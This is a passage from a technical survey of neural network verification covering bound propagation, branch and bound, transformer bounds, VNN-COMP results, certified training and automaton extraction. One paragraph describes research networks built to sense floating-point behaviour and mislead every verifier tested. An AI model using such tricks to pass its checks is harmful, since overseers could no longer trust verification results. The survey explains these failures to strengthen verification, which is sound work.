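The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can have any slope a from 0 to 1 and, unlike in a zonotope, need not be parallel to the upper one. Both methods set a to either 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. This is 0 if the range extends further below zero than above it, and 1 if it extends further above.

In the example, the upper bounds on the two terms are ½x + ½ and −½x + ½, which add up to 1. The range is symmetric, so the two lower-bound slopes, a = 0 and a = 1, tie. DeepPoly uses a = 0 in a tie, and the lower bounds add up to 0. CROWN uses a = 1, so the lower bounds are x and −x, which also add up to 0. Both methods give [0, 1] for y. For ReLU(x) alone, DeepPoly gives [0, 1] but CROWN gives [−1, 1]. DeepPoly would also give ReLU(x) a lower bound of −1 if the input range extended even slightly further above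 zero than below it.

In a deeper network, the analyser starts from the quantity it wants to bound and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its linear bound until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. If the inputs lie within ε of a point x₀ in every coordinate, the smallest value of w·x + b is

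w·x₀ + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Singh and colleagues demonstrate DeepPoly on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each term is at most 2, so intervals give an upper bound of 4. DeepPoly bounds the two terms from above with the linear functions ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. When these are added, x₂ cancels and leaves x₁ + 2, so the upper bound is 3, compared with a true maximum of 2.

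Working backwards also helps with the final comparison between classes. The network's first output lies between 1 and 5.5 and its second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from them alone which output is larger. But the first output equals the second plus 1 plus a quantity that is never negative, so it is always larger by at least 1. This proves that the network gives the same answer for every input in the region.

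DeepPoly allows only one linear lower bound per neuron, although a ReLU satisfies both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. If every neuron had two, the number of combinations could grow exponentially as the analyser substituted them through the layers. With one bound per neuron, CROWN's running time is proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, because it needs a separate backward calculation for every layer.

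The choice of lower line substantially affects how much robustness a verifier can prove. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always makes the two lines parallel. Zhang and colleagues compared the largest ε for which Fast-Lin and CROWN could each prove robustness. CROWN's choice of slope increased this ε by 19–26% on average in networks with four or seven layers of 1,024 neurons each. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a poor search can only loosen the bound.

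Computers round their results, so a proof about real-number arithmetic may not cover the network that actually runs. DeepPoly accounts for rounding, as does DeepZ, a zonotope analyser introduced a year earlier in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018).

### What the bounds describe

On any single run, each neuron has one value. If x is 0.3, the two ReLU terms are 0.3 and 0, and nothing in the network corresponds to ε₁ or to the interval [0, 1]. The range exists because the analyst has not specified the input. Its shape depends on the abstract domain, so the same two neurons have several descriptions above.

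A belief state is different, because the network itself encodes it. Even if the activations on one input encode the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), the activations are exact numbers, so an analysis of that input alone would have no uncertainty to bound. An analysis of a region of inputs would bound the set of activations, and so the set of beliefs that the network might encode.

### Branch and bound

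A verifier that uses only intervals can prove that y ≤ 1½ in the example by splitting the inputs at zero. Without the split, the bound [0, 2] is too loose to settle the property. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and y lies in [0, 1]. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and y again lies in [0, 1]. The property therefore holds for the whole region. Sintzoff used the same case splitting for a × a.

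If the property were y ≤ 0.9 instead, the same split would not settle it, but running the network on x = 1 gives y = 1, which is a counterexample.

Branch and bound repeats these steps. The verifier writes the property as a requirement that some quantity, such as 1½ − y, is never negative. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) splits a region when ℓ < 0 ≤ u, where ℓ and u are the computed lower and upper bounds on that quantity. If ℓ is at least zero, the verifier can discard the region, because the property holds everywhere in it. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that the quantity's value at any input is also an upper bound on its minimum, so quick searches for inputs that violate the property can run alongside the proof.

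The verifier can split the inputs or the neurons. Splitting inputs works well when few of them vary. Singh and colleagues used it to prove robustness to image rotations, dividing the range of angles into small pieces and verifying each one separately. But with 784 independent pixels, halving every range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

Alternatively, a verifier can split a ReLU, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes as dividing a region into one part where the ReLU's input is negative and another where it is not. In the first part the ReLU outputs zero, and in the second it outputs its input, so the analysis of that ReLU is exact in both. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is affine on the remaining region, and a linear program can decide whether the property holds there. For ReLU networks, splitting therefore guarantees a definite answer given enough time. *Branch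 and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows that several earlier verifiers are special cases of branch and bound, and reports that its own splitting strategy handles image networks on which those verifiers often fail.

Exact verification can take a lot of computation. Twenty ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign give up to 1,048,576 combinations of signs, and each further ReLU can double that number. Good bounds let the verifier discard many combinations at once, but they do not remove the worst case. Finding the exact smallest input change that alters a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete. Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take several hours on a network with only 300 neurons.

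### Why attention is harder than ReLU

Attention does several things that affine layers and ReLUs do not. At every position, affine operations produce three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight on position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)).

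The output is the average of the value vectors, using these weights.

An affine layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Suppose a query q and a key k both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², so it lies in [0, 1]. An interval analysis gives [−1, 1] because it multiplies the end points of the two intervals without tracking that q and k are equal. The sign rules lose information in the same way on y × y.

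Linear bound propagation needs a plane that lies below the product and another that lies above it. For q and k between −1 and 1, (q + 1)(k + 1) and (1 − q)(1 − k) are never negative. Expanding these products gives two valid lower planes:

qk ≥ −q − k − 1

qk ≥ q + k − 1

Each plane is exact along two edges of the square of possible values but very loose at the opposite corner. At q = k = 1, the first plane gives −3, although the product is 1. An analyser that used only this plane would get a worse lower bound for the product than with plain intervals.

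Softmax adds a different problem, because every weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact smallest weighted average when the analyser has only a separate interval for each score. Raising one score always pulls the average towards that position's value, so the extremes occur when every score is at one end of its interval. For the minimum, the positions with the smallest values take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest. The verifier sorts the positions by value and tries each possible split between the two groups, which takes K + 1 trials for K positions instead of 2ᴷ.

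If two positions have values 0 and 1 and scores between −1 and 1, their weighted average can range from 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, to about 0.88. These bounds are the best possible if the scores vary independently. But if both scores equal the same x, the weights are equal and the average is always 0.5. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can improve on their bounds using only the score intervals, so tighter bounds require relations between the scores, such as this equality.

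The improvement can still be large. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested small attention models that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, dividing each image into 16 patches. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, CROWN proved robustness for 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and their method did so for 77.8%. With all ten digits, the figures were 0.1% and 1.2%. In selected experiments on small attention models, their method took under 0.1 seconds per case and CROWN took 0.1–0.2 seconds. A branch-and-bound verifier took 268–395 seconds.

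Layer normalisation, which keeps a transformer's activations at a similar scale, is a third difficulty. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) explains that it divides by a standard deviation calculated from the activations, which involves a square root. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the range after division becomes very wide. The paper tests a replacement built from simpler operations, but no longer recommends it for large models.

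### Combining two bounds on a product

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the bounds on products by using both planes. Its method, BuFFeT, builds on Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier, which always uses the first plane.

The larger of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, and it is at least as tight as either. But the maximum of two planes has a crease, so it is no longer linear, and passing it through many layers would multiply the number of cases. Liu and colleagues rewrite it with a ReLU. If A and B are the two planes, then

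max(A, B) = A + ReLU(B − A).

Verifiers already have a linear lower bound for ReLU, a line with slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives

A + α(B − A) = (1 − α)A + αB,

which is a weighted average of the two planes. It is a single plane again, and it is sound for every α from 0 to 1. The upper bounds work in the same way, with a minimum instead of a maximum.

For q and k between −1 and 1, the averaged lower plane is (2α − 1)(q + k) − 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, its minimum is −3. With α = ½, the q and k terms cancel and the bound is −1, which is exact if q and k are independent. If both equal x, the true minimum of qk is 0, so the bound is still loose because the planes hold for any q and k in the range, and averaging them does not add the constraint that q = k.

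BuFFeT chooses α in two ways. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, picks 0 or 1 by comparing areas, as DeepPoly does for ordinary ReLUs. With either value, it would get −3 in this example. The optimising version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the α values together to raise the lower bound on the network's margin, and stops as soon as that bound is positive. For softmax, both versions follow the earlier verifier, which replaces the exponential and the reciprocal with linear bounds and treats the final multiplication as another product.

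Liu and colleagues tested ten transformers that classify film or business reviews as positive or negative, with 140 verification tasks for each. In each task, they let the vector representing one word vary and looked for the largest radius within which they could prove that the classification stayed the same. For one-layer transformers, the radii were similar to those of the earlier verifier. For six-layer transformers, they were up to 1.8 times as large with the rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, and up to 3.6 times as large with the optimising version, o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, they were up to about 2.7 times as large. Compared with the earlier verifier, o-BuFFeT did worse in one task and r-BuFFeT in a few.

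These figures are the largest gains, and the typical improvement can be much smaller. In a separate test on a three-layer model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and compared the lower bounds on the margin. The optimising version improved the bound by 0.46% on average, a tighter treatment of softmax by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%. A small improvement can still matter if it moves the bound above zero, but the bounds on products were evidently not the main source of imprecision in this model.

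The optimisation is also slow. For the six-layer model of film reviews, the average time was 11 seconds for the earlier verifier, 13 for r-BuFFeT and 974 for o-BuFFeT. Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT took 33 to 97 times as long as the earlier verifier. It begins with random values of α, so its first bounds can be worse than those it is meant to improve. In one example, it took about 100 steps to prove the property, which the earlier verifier had already proved, and about 600 to improve on that verifier's bounds. In another, the earlier verifier failed and o-BuFFeT succeeded after about 800 steps.

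The models with one to six layers use a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the experiments on them avoid that difficulty. The input region also limits what the proofs mean. It contains the infinitely many vectors within a set radius of a word's vector, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few of them may correspond to actual words. A proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside the region.

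## How far do these bounds scale, and can better abstractions be learned?

Verifiers can now settle most test questions about networks with up to a few million parameters, and some about much larger ones. Their success depends more on a network's structure and training than on its size. Researchers have also begun to search automatically for better abstract transformers, in some cases by having language models write them.

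### What current verifiers can handle

The broadest evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, which fewer entrants had voted to include. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks for the 2026 edition.

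α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines α-CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, and a new tool called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

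These totals make verification look easier than it is. About a third of the 2026 instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have only 4,000 parameters. Excluding safeNLP lowers α,β-CROWN's share from 94% to 91%. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
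| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN solved every instance that uses it. Some of those instances allow only a single pixel to change, which keeps the input region small. The ViT networks are simplified transformers with two or three layers, no layer normalisation and nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet16, yet they account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved in 2026.

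The ViT figures make verification look somewhat harder than it is. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers removed images for which a quick search found a counterexample or a simple CROWN-like method found a proof. But many instances in the 2026 competition as a whole were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the regular instances.

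### Can the answers be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that claims a proof usually provides nothing to check, so users have to trust that it has no bugs. The organisers would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers for false proofs. All 50 of its instances in 2025 had a hidden counterexample, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 instances had both a reported proof and a counterexample. NNV ranked first on that benchmark under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples. When the organisers allowed a rounding error of one millionth, they counted 19 of its proofs as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV includes a method that gives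 only probabilistic guarantees, which may partly explain the wrong proofs.

The scoring discourages guesses but does not rule them out. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool gains on average from any guess that is more than 93.75% likely to be right. One entrant, SobolBox, openly guesses by sampling the network's outputs and reporting that a property holds if the samples make a violation look unlikely.

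In 2026, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances of the ViT benchmark, but this result should also be treated with caution. The benchmark's designers had removed the images with easy counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On two other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

### Why exact answers are hard

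Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *SAT ReLU*, another VNN-COMP benchmark, illustrates why by encoding 3-SAT problems as networks. A 3-SAT problem asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

Here is one way to build such a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the first output is

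y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause neurons),

which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to detect these. For each variable x, the network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these terms. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then exactly a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that always decides whether such an input exists can solve any 3-SAT problem.

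This describes the worst case. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which had up to 100 variables each. But the difficulty explains why, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning they sometimes return "unknown".

### Why approximate bounds become loose

Approximate bounds are much faster to compute than exact ones, but their errors can grow with depth. Suppose a layer replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying the layer twice restores a and b. If both start between −1 and 1, interval analysis makes the ranges √2 times wider at every layer, because it treats the two numbers as unrelated. After 20 layers, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide.

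Zonotopes avoid this error because they handle affine layers exactly. They still add error at every ReLU whose input can have either sign, and later weights can magnify it. Wider ranges also make later ReLUs more likely to have inputs of either sign, which adds more error.

Choosing a different network for the same function does not always avoid the problem. For example, when x is between −δ and δ, |x| reaches its maximum at both ends. An interval upper bound is exact only if all the neurons that affect the result reach the extremes assumed in the calculation at the same input. Here they would have to reach the same extremes at both −δ and δ. But a neuron in the first layer computes ax + c, which is highest at one end and lowest at the other. So no ReLU network for |x| can have exact interval bounds on all such regions.

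Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a more general result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

Linear bounds can also be loose. The larger of two numbers a and b can be written as b + ReLU(a − b). If both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear upper bound on the ReLU is ½(a − b) + ½, so the upper bound on the larger number is ½(a + b) + ½. When both numbers are 1, this bound is 1½, although the correct value is 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some simple functions of several variables, even the tightest convex bounds that treat each ReLU separately are inexact, whichever ReLU network computes the function.

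A verifier can still reach the right answer under both theorems by splitting cases. If it considers a ≥ b and a ≤ b separately, the larger number is a in the first case and b in the second, so the bound is exact. The theorems imply that a verifier must split cases or use bounds that consider several neurons together for at least part of its analysis.

### Training networks to be easier to bound

Although some functions have no exactly boundable network, the way a network computes a function can still make a large difference. Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU simply outputs z. One could replace it with

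2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z. But both new ReLUs have inputs of either sign, and the zonotope range grows from [1, 3] to [½, 3½]. The designers of a VNN-COMP benchmark called Relusplitter use this kind of change to make networks harder to verify without altering what they compute.

Certified training instead adapts the network to the bounds. For each training image, it computes interval bounds on the network's scores over all allowed changes to the image. It then adjusts the weights so that the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. This tends to produce weights that keep the intervals narrow.

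Training for narrow intervals lowers accuracy on ordinary images because the weights that keep the intervals narrow also restrict what the network can learn. The worst-case scores may also be impossible to reach together, in which case the training guards against cases that never occur. MTL-IBP softens the requirement by combining the interval loss with the loss on a single difficult image found by search. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All figures are percentages of 10,000 test images, and the allowed change is how much each pixel can vary on a scale from 0 to 1.

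| Dataset, allowed change | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

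Ordinary image classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks that are provably robust to changes of 8/255 on about a third of the images are more than 30 percentage points less accurate.

The two networks for changes of 2/255 show how verification can distort a comparison. The verifier proves robustness on fewer images for the wide network but times out on more than twice as many. If every timeout were a robust image, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but these results are not enough to determine whether it is.

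The 2026 competition included 60 instances from these six networks, among them 18 that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most of these proofs assume that the network calculates with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can get different results.

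This affected the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Accepting near misses would have created a different problem, because relaxing a property can make a true statement false. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed version.

Under the 2026 organisers' compromise, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, but its output may miss a violation by up to 0.0001. In that case, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. They decide borderline cases by running the network with fixed software versions, which makes the verdicts reproducible, though another computer might still produce a different result.

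In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. Using such networks, the researchers could mislead every verifier they tested. Rounding a verifier's bounds outwards keeps a proof about real numbers valid, but does not by itself cover every order in which a processor might add numbers.

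These networks were designed to deceive, whereas in an ordinary network rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so it matters mainly when the proved margin is very small. But the attack matters if the network's developer might be dishonest or someone could have tampered with the weights.

### Bounding the effect of quantisation

Developers often quantise a network, rounding its weights and activations to small integers so that it takes less memory and runs faster. Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes to bound how much quantisation can change the network's output over a region of inputs.

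A neuron in Debbas and colleagues' quantised networks rounds its value to the nearest integer, then clamps the result to between 0 and a maximum C. They enclose the combined operation between two parallel lines, which adds only one new variable to the zonotope. Handling rounding and clamping separately would add a new variable and some extra error at each step.

For example, if a value x lies between 1.2 and 3.4 and C is larger than 3, the output is 1, 2 or 3. The lines x − ½ and x + ½ enclose this output, giving a range from 0.7 to 3.9. In a constrained zonotope, the analyser can add the constraints that the output is at least 1 and at most 3. Debbas and colleagues prove that their lines are sound in every case, and that no other sound pair of parallel lines is closer together. Adding further constraints narrowed the final bounds by less than 0.6%, and the simpler version was 35–46% faster.

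Debbas and colleagues ran their experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 neurons each. Constrained zonotopes gave much narrower bounds than an existing method on small input regions, but wider bounds on larger ones. This may be because Debbas and colleagues analyse the original and quantised networks separately and subtract the results, while the existing method tracks the difference between the networks through the layers.

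Quantisation can also remove some of the differences between results from different processors, because integer sums give the same result in any order as long as no number overflows.

### Searching among sound transformers

Researchers design most abstract transformers by hand, one for each operation in each domain. To keep the analysis fast, they often use a rule that is less precise than the domain allows. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) replaces this fixed rule with a search over many sound results.

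One example uses octagons, a domain that can bound sums and differences of two variables. Suppose an analyser has established that x ≤ 10, y ≥ 1 and x − y ≤ −1, and the program then sets x to x − y. ELINA, a widely used library, uses only the separate ranges of x and y, so it bounds the new x by 10 − 1 = 9. The inequality x − y ≤ −1 gives a bound of −1. In the example program, the analyser needs this tighter bound to prove that x never becomes positive.

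A weighted average of two sound upper bounds is also sound. In this case the average is

(1 − λ) × 9 + λ × (−1) = 9 − 10λ,

and an analyser can improve it by increasing λ from 0 to 1. This is a very simple version of the method. Gomber and colleagues construct a space of sound results for a wide range of linear and quadratic operations, and then follow the gradient towards more precise ones. α-CROWN adjusts its slopes in much the same way.

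The construction guarantees soundness, so the search can stop at any time and still give a valid result. On three domains, the method reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

It can also analyse several instructions together. Suppose x − y = 20, and a program sets x to x + y and then doubles y. The relation holds again after both instructions, but between them it becomes x − 2y = 20, which octagons cannot express because of the coefficient 2. An analyser that takes one instruction at a time therefore loses the relation, however precise its rules are. Treating the two instructions as a single operation preserves it.

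These experiments concern ordinary programs, but the sequence matters in a network for the same reason. Composing the best abstract transformer for each layer does not generally give the best description of the whole network.

### Transformers written by language models

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, a language model writes abstract transformers for verifying neural networks, using a small language made for this purpose. A program checks each proposed transformer for errors such as undefined names, and a second model tries to repair them. Z3, an automated solver, then tries to prove the transformer sound for every possible abstract input.

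If the proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample. The system also calculates a score for how unsound the rule is, which is zero if the rule is sound. The language model receives both and tries again. Unlike a pass or fail result, the score shows whether a new attempt is closer to being sound.

The main worked example is HardSigmoid, an activation function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. For ReLU, the line joining the two ends of the graph is always a sound upper bound, so a model might try the same rule here. But for inputs between −4 and 4, that line is only 0.875 at x = 3, below the function's value of 1. Such a counterexample would give the model evidence that a different rule is needed when the range includes the upper bend.

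The solver guarantees soundness here, so nobody has to trust the language model. But the proof covers each rule only as written in the special language, so the software that turns the rules into a working verifier also has to be correct. The system's transformers were about as precise as hand-written ones for common operations. The system also found precise transformers for more complex operations that had none in the literature.

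In Vibecheck, by comparison, AI wrote an entire verifier without any such proof. The evidence for its soundness comes from testing. In the 2026 competition, the organisers found no wrong answers from it on the regular benchmarks and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

A network can also serve as the abstract transformer. *Neural Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber and Singh, 2025) trains networks that take an interval or octagon as input and produce the description that should hold after an operation. This is close to asking whether language models compute abstract states, except that here the abstract descriptions are the training data. Training can penalise a network for leaving out possible results, but it cannot guarantee that the network will include them all on a new input. A guarantee would require checking each output or verifying the trained network. Because these networks are differentiable,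 an analysis tool can use gradients to search for useful facts about a loop.

### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Shrinking the network first can also make verification easier. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(2x) and ReLU(3x), and the network adds their outputs. An analyser can merge them into one neuron with an uncertain input weight between 2 and 3, and double its output. At x = 1, the merged network gives a range from 4 to 6, which includes the true answer of 5.

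Adding the output weights can be unsound when they have opposite signs. If the original network subtracted the second output from the first, the weights would sum to 1 − 1 = 0 and the merged network would always output 0, but the true output at x = 1 would be −1. A sound merger must therefore allow a wider range for the output weight.

*Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) develops a general theory of replacing a network's weights with elements of an abstract domain, such as intervals or octagons, and works out which activation functions allow a sound result. Earlier work had covered only intervals and ReLU.

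The merged network is a smaller description of the original that, unlike a probe, is guaranteed to cover its behaviour. But because neurons are grouped for convenience, a merged neuron may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the sign of a variable. Merging neurons that behave very differently also makes the bounds too loose to be useful.

### What should a verifier prove about a language model?

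Even a perfect verifier can only prove a property that someone has specified. Robustness around an image is easy to write down, and for aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can specify which advice the network should give for a range of distances and speeds.

The networks in SafeNLP classify sentences from two datasets, one for detecting when a user asks if they are talking to a robot and one about medical questions. The designers took each sentence of the relevant class and made variations by changing characters, words or phrasing. A language model converted the variations into vectors of 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains these vectors, and the property is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

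In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. As with the word vectors in Liu and colleagues' tests, a counterexample may not correspond to any real text, and a proof does not cover phrasings outside the box. A proof also covers only the small classifier, so it does not show that a chatbot would then answer honestly.

The property "the model never gives harmful advice" is much harder to express. A verifier needs a condition on the network's numerical outputs, but whether advice is harmful depends on what the text means, who reads it and what they do next. A new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express nonlinear conditions and relations between several networks, but it does not define harm.

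One could train a second network to recognise harmful text and use its score as the condition. The VNN-COMP benchmark cGAN already does something similar with images. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. A proof then shows only that the second network would accept every image in the region, and it may judge some of them wrongly.

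## How is a finite automaton extracted from a trained network?

The verifiers described so far analyse a network layer by layer. Another approach is to find a much simpler machine that behaves the same way and analyse that instead. The most studied candidate is the finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time, using a table to look up its next state from the current state and symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string contains an even number of a's. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called the regular languages.

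### Clustering hidden states

Researchers first extracted automata from recurrent neural networks (RNNs). Like finite automata, RNNs read one symbol at a time, computing each hidden state from the previous one and the next symbol. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) traces the original method to work by Giles and colleagues in the early 1990s.

The researcher runs the network on many strings, records its hidden states and groups nearby ones into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton. If hidden states in cluster 1 lead to cluster 2 when the network reads the symbol a, the automaton gets a transition from state 1 to state 2 labelled a. Theory suggests this should work, because Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN that robustly recognises a regular language must arrange its hidden states to match an automaton for that language.

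The hard part is choosing the clusters. One early method divides each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals. Even with only two intervals per dimension, a 50-dimensional hidden state has 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran this method for 1,000 seconds per network. It never produced a complete automaton, and the partial ones often had over 60,000 states. The other common method, k-means, requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. If that number is too small, k-means merges hidden states that behave differently and doesn't detect the mistake.

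Clusters can also form a plausible state machine in a network that has learned nothing. For the small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, X compared the transitions between activation clusters with the true ones. When the symbols clearly revealed the state, the error (KL divergence) was 0.114 for the trained transformer, 0.120 for an untrained one, and 0.359 for random labels. Training made a clear difference only in the case of middle difficulty, where the error was 0.221 with training and 0.271 without. In the hardest case, the clusters did no better than random labels.

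Ginn and colleagues use clustering to extract transducers, which are automata that also produce output, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". For Cebuano, the extracted transducer was right 86.5% of the time, the same as a handwritten one, which can take an expert about forty hours to write. For Tagalog, the extracted transducer was right 38.3% of the time and the handwritten one 77.8%. However, they trained their RNNs with a penalty that encourages automaton-like behaviour, and they measured how often the transducers' outputs were correct, not how often they matched the network's. Their results therefore show that extraction can produce a useful program, but don't show that networks trained without that penalty contain one.

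### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm learns an unknown automaton without choosing clusters in advance. The learner puts two kinds of question to a teacher. In a membership query, it asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a given string. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

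Suppose the unknown automaton accepts strings of a's whose length is a multiple of three. L* first learns that the empty string is accepted while "a" and "aa" are not. So far "a" and "aa" look the same, so L* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string. The teacher replies with the counterexample "aaa". L* now also tests what happens when another "a" follows each string:

| String so far | Accepted as it is? | Accepted after one more "a"? |
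|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |
| aaa | yes | no |

Strings with different rows must lead to different states, because some continuation distinguishes them. There are three different rows, and the row for "aaa" matches the first, so the third "a" leads back to the start. L* proposes this three-state automaton, which is correct.

Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, but L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states if a teacher answers its membership and equivalence queries.

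### Using a network as the teacher

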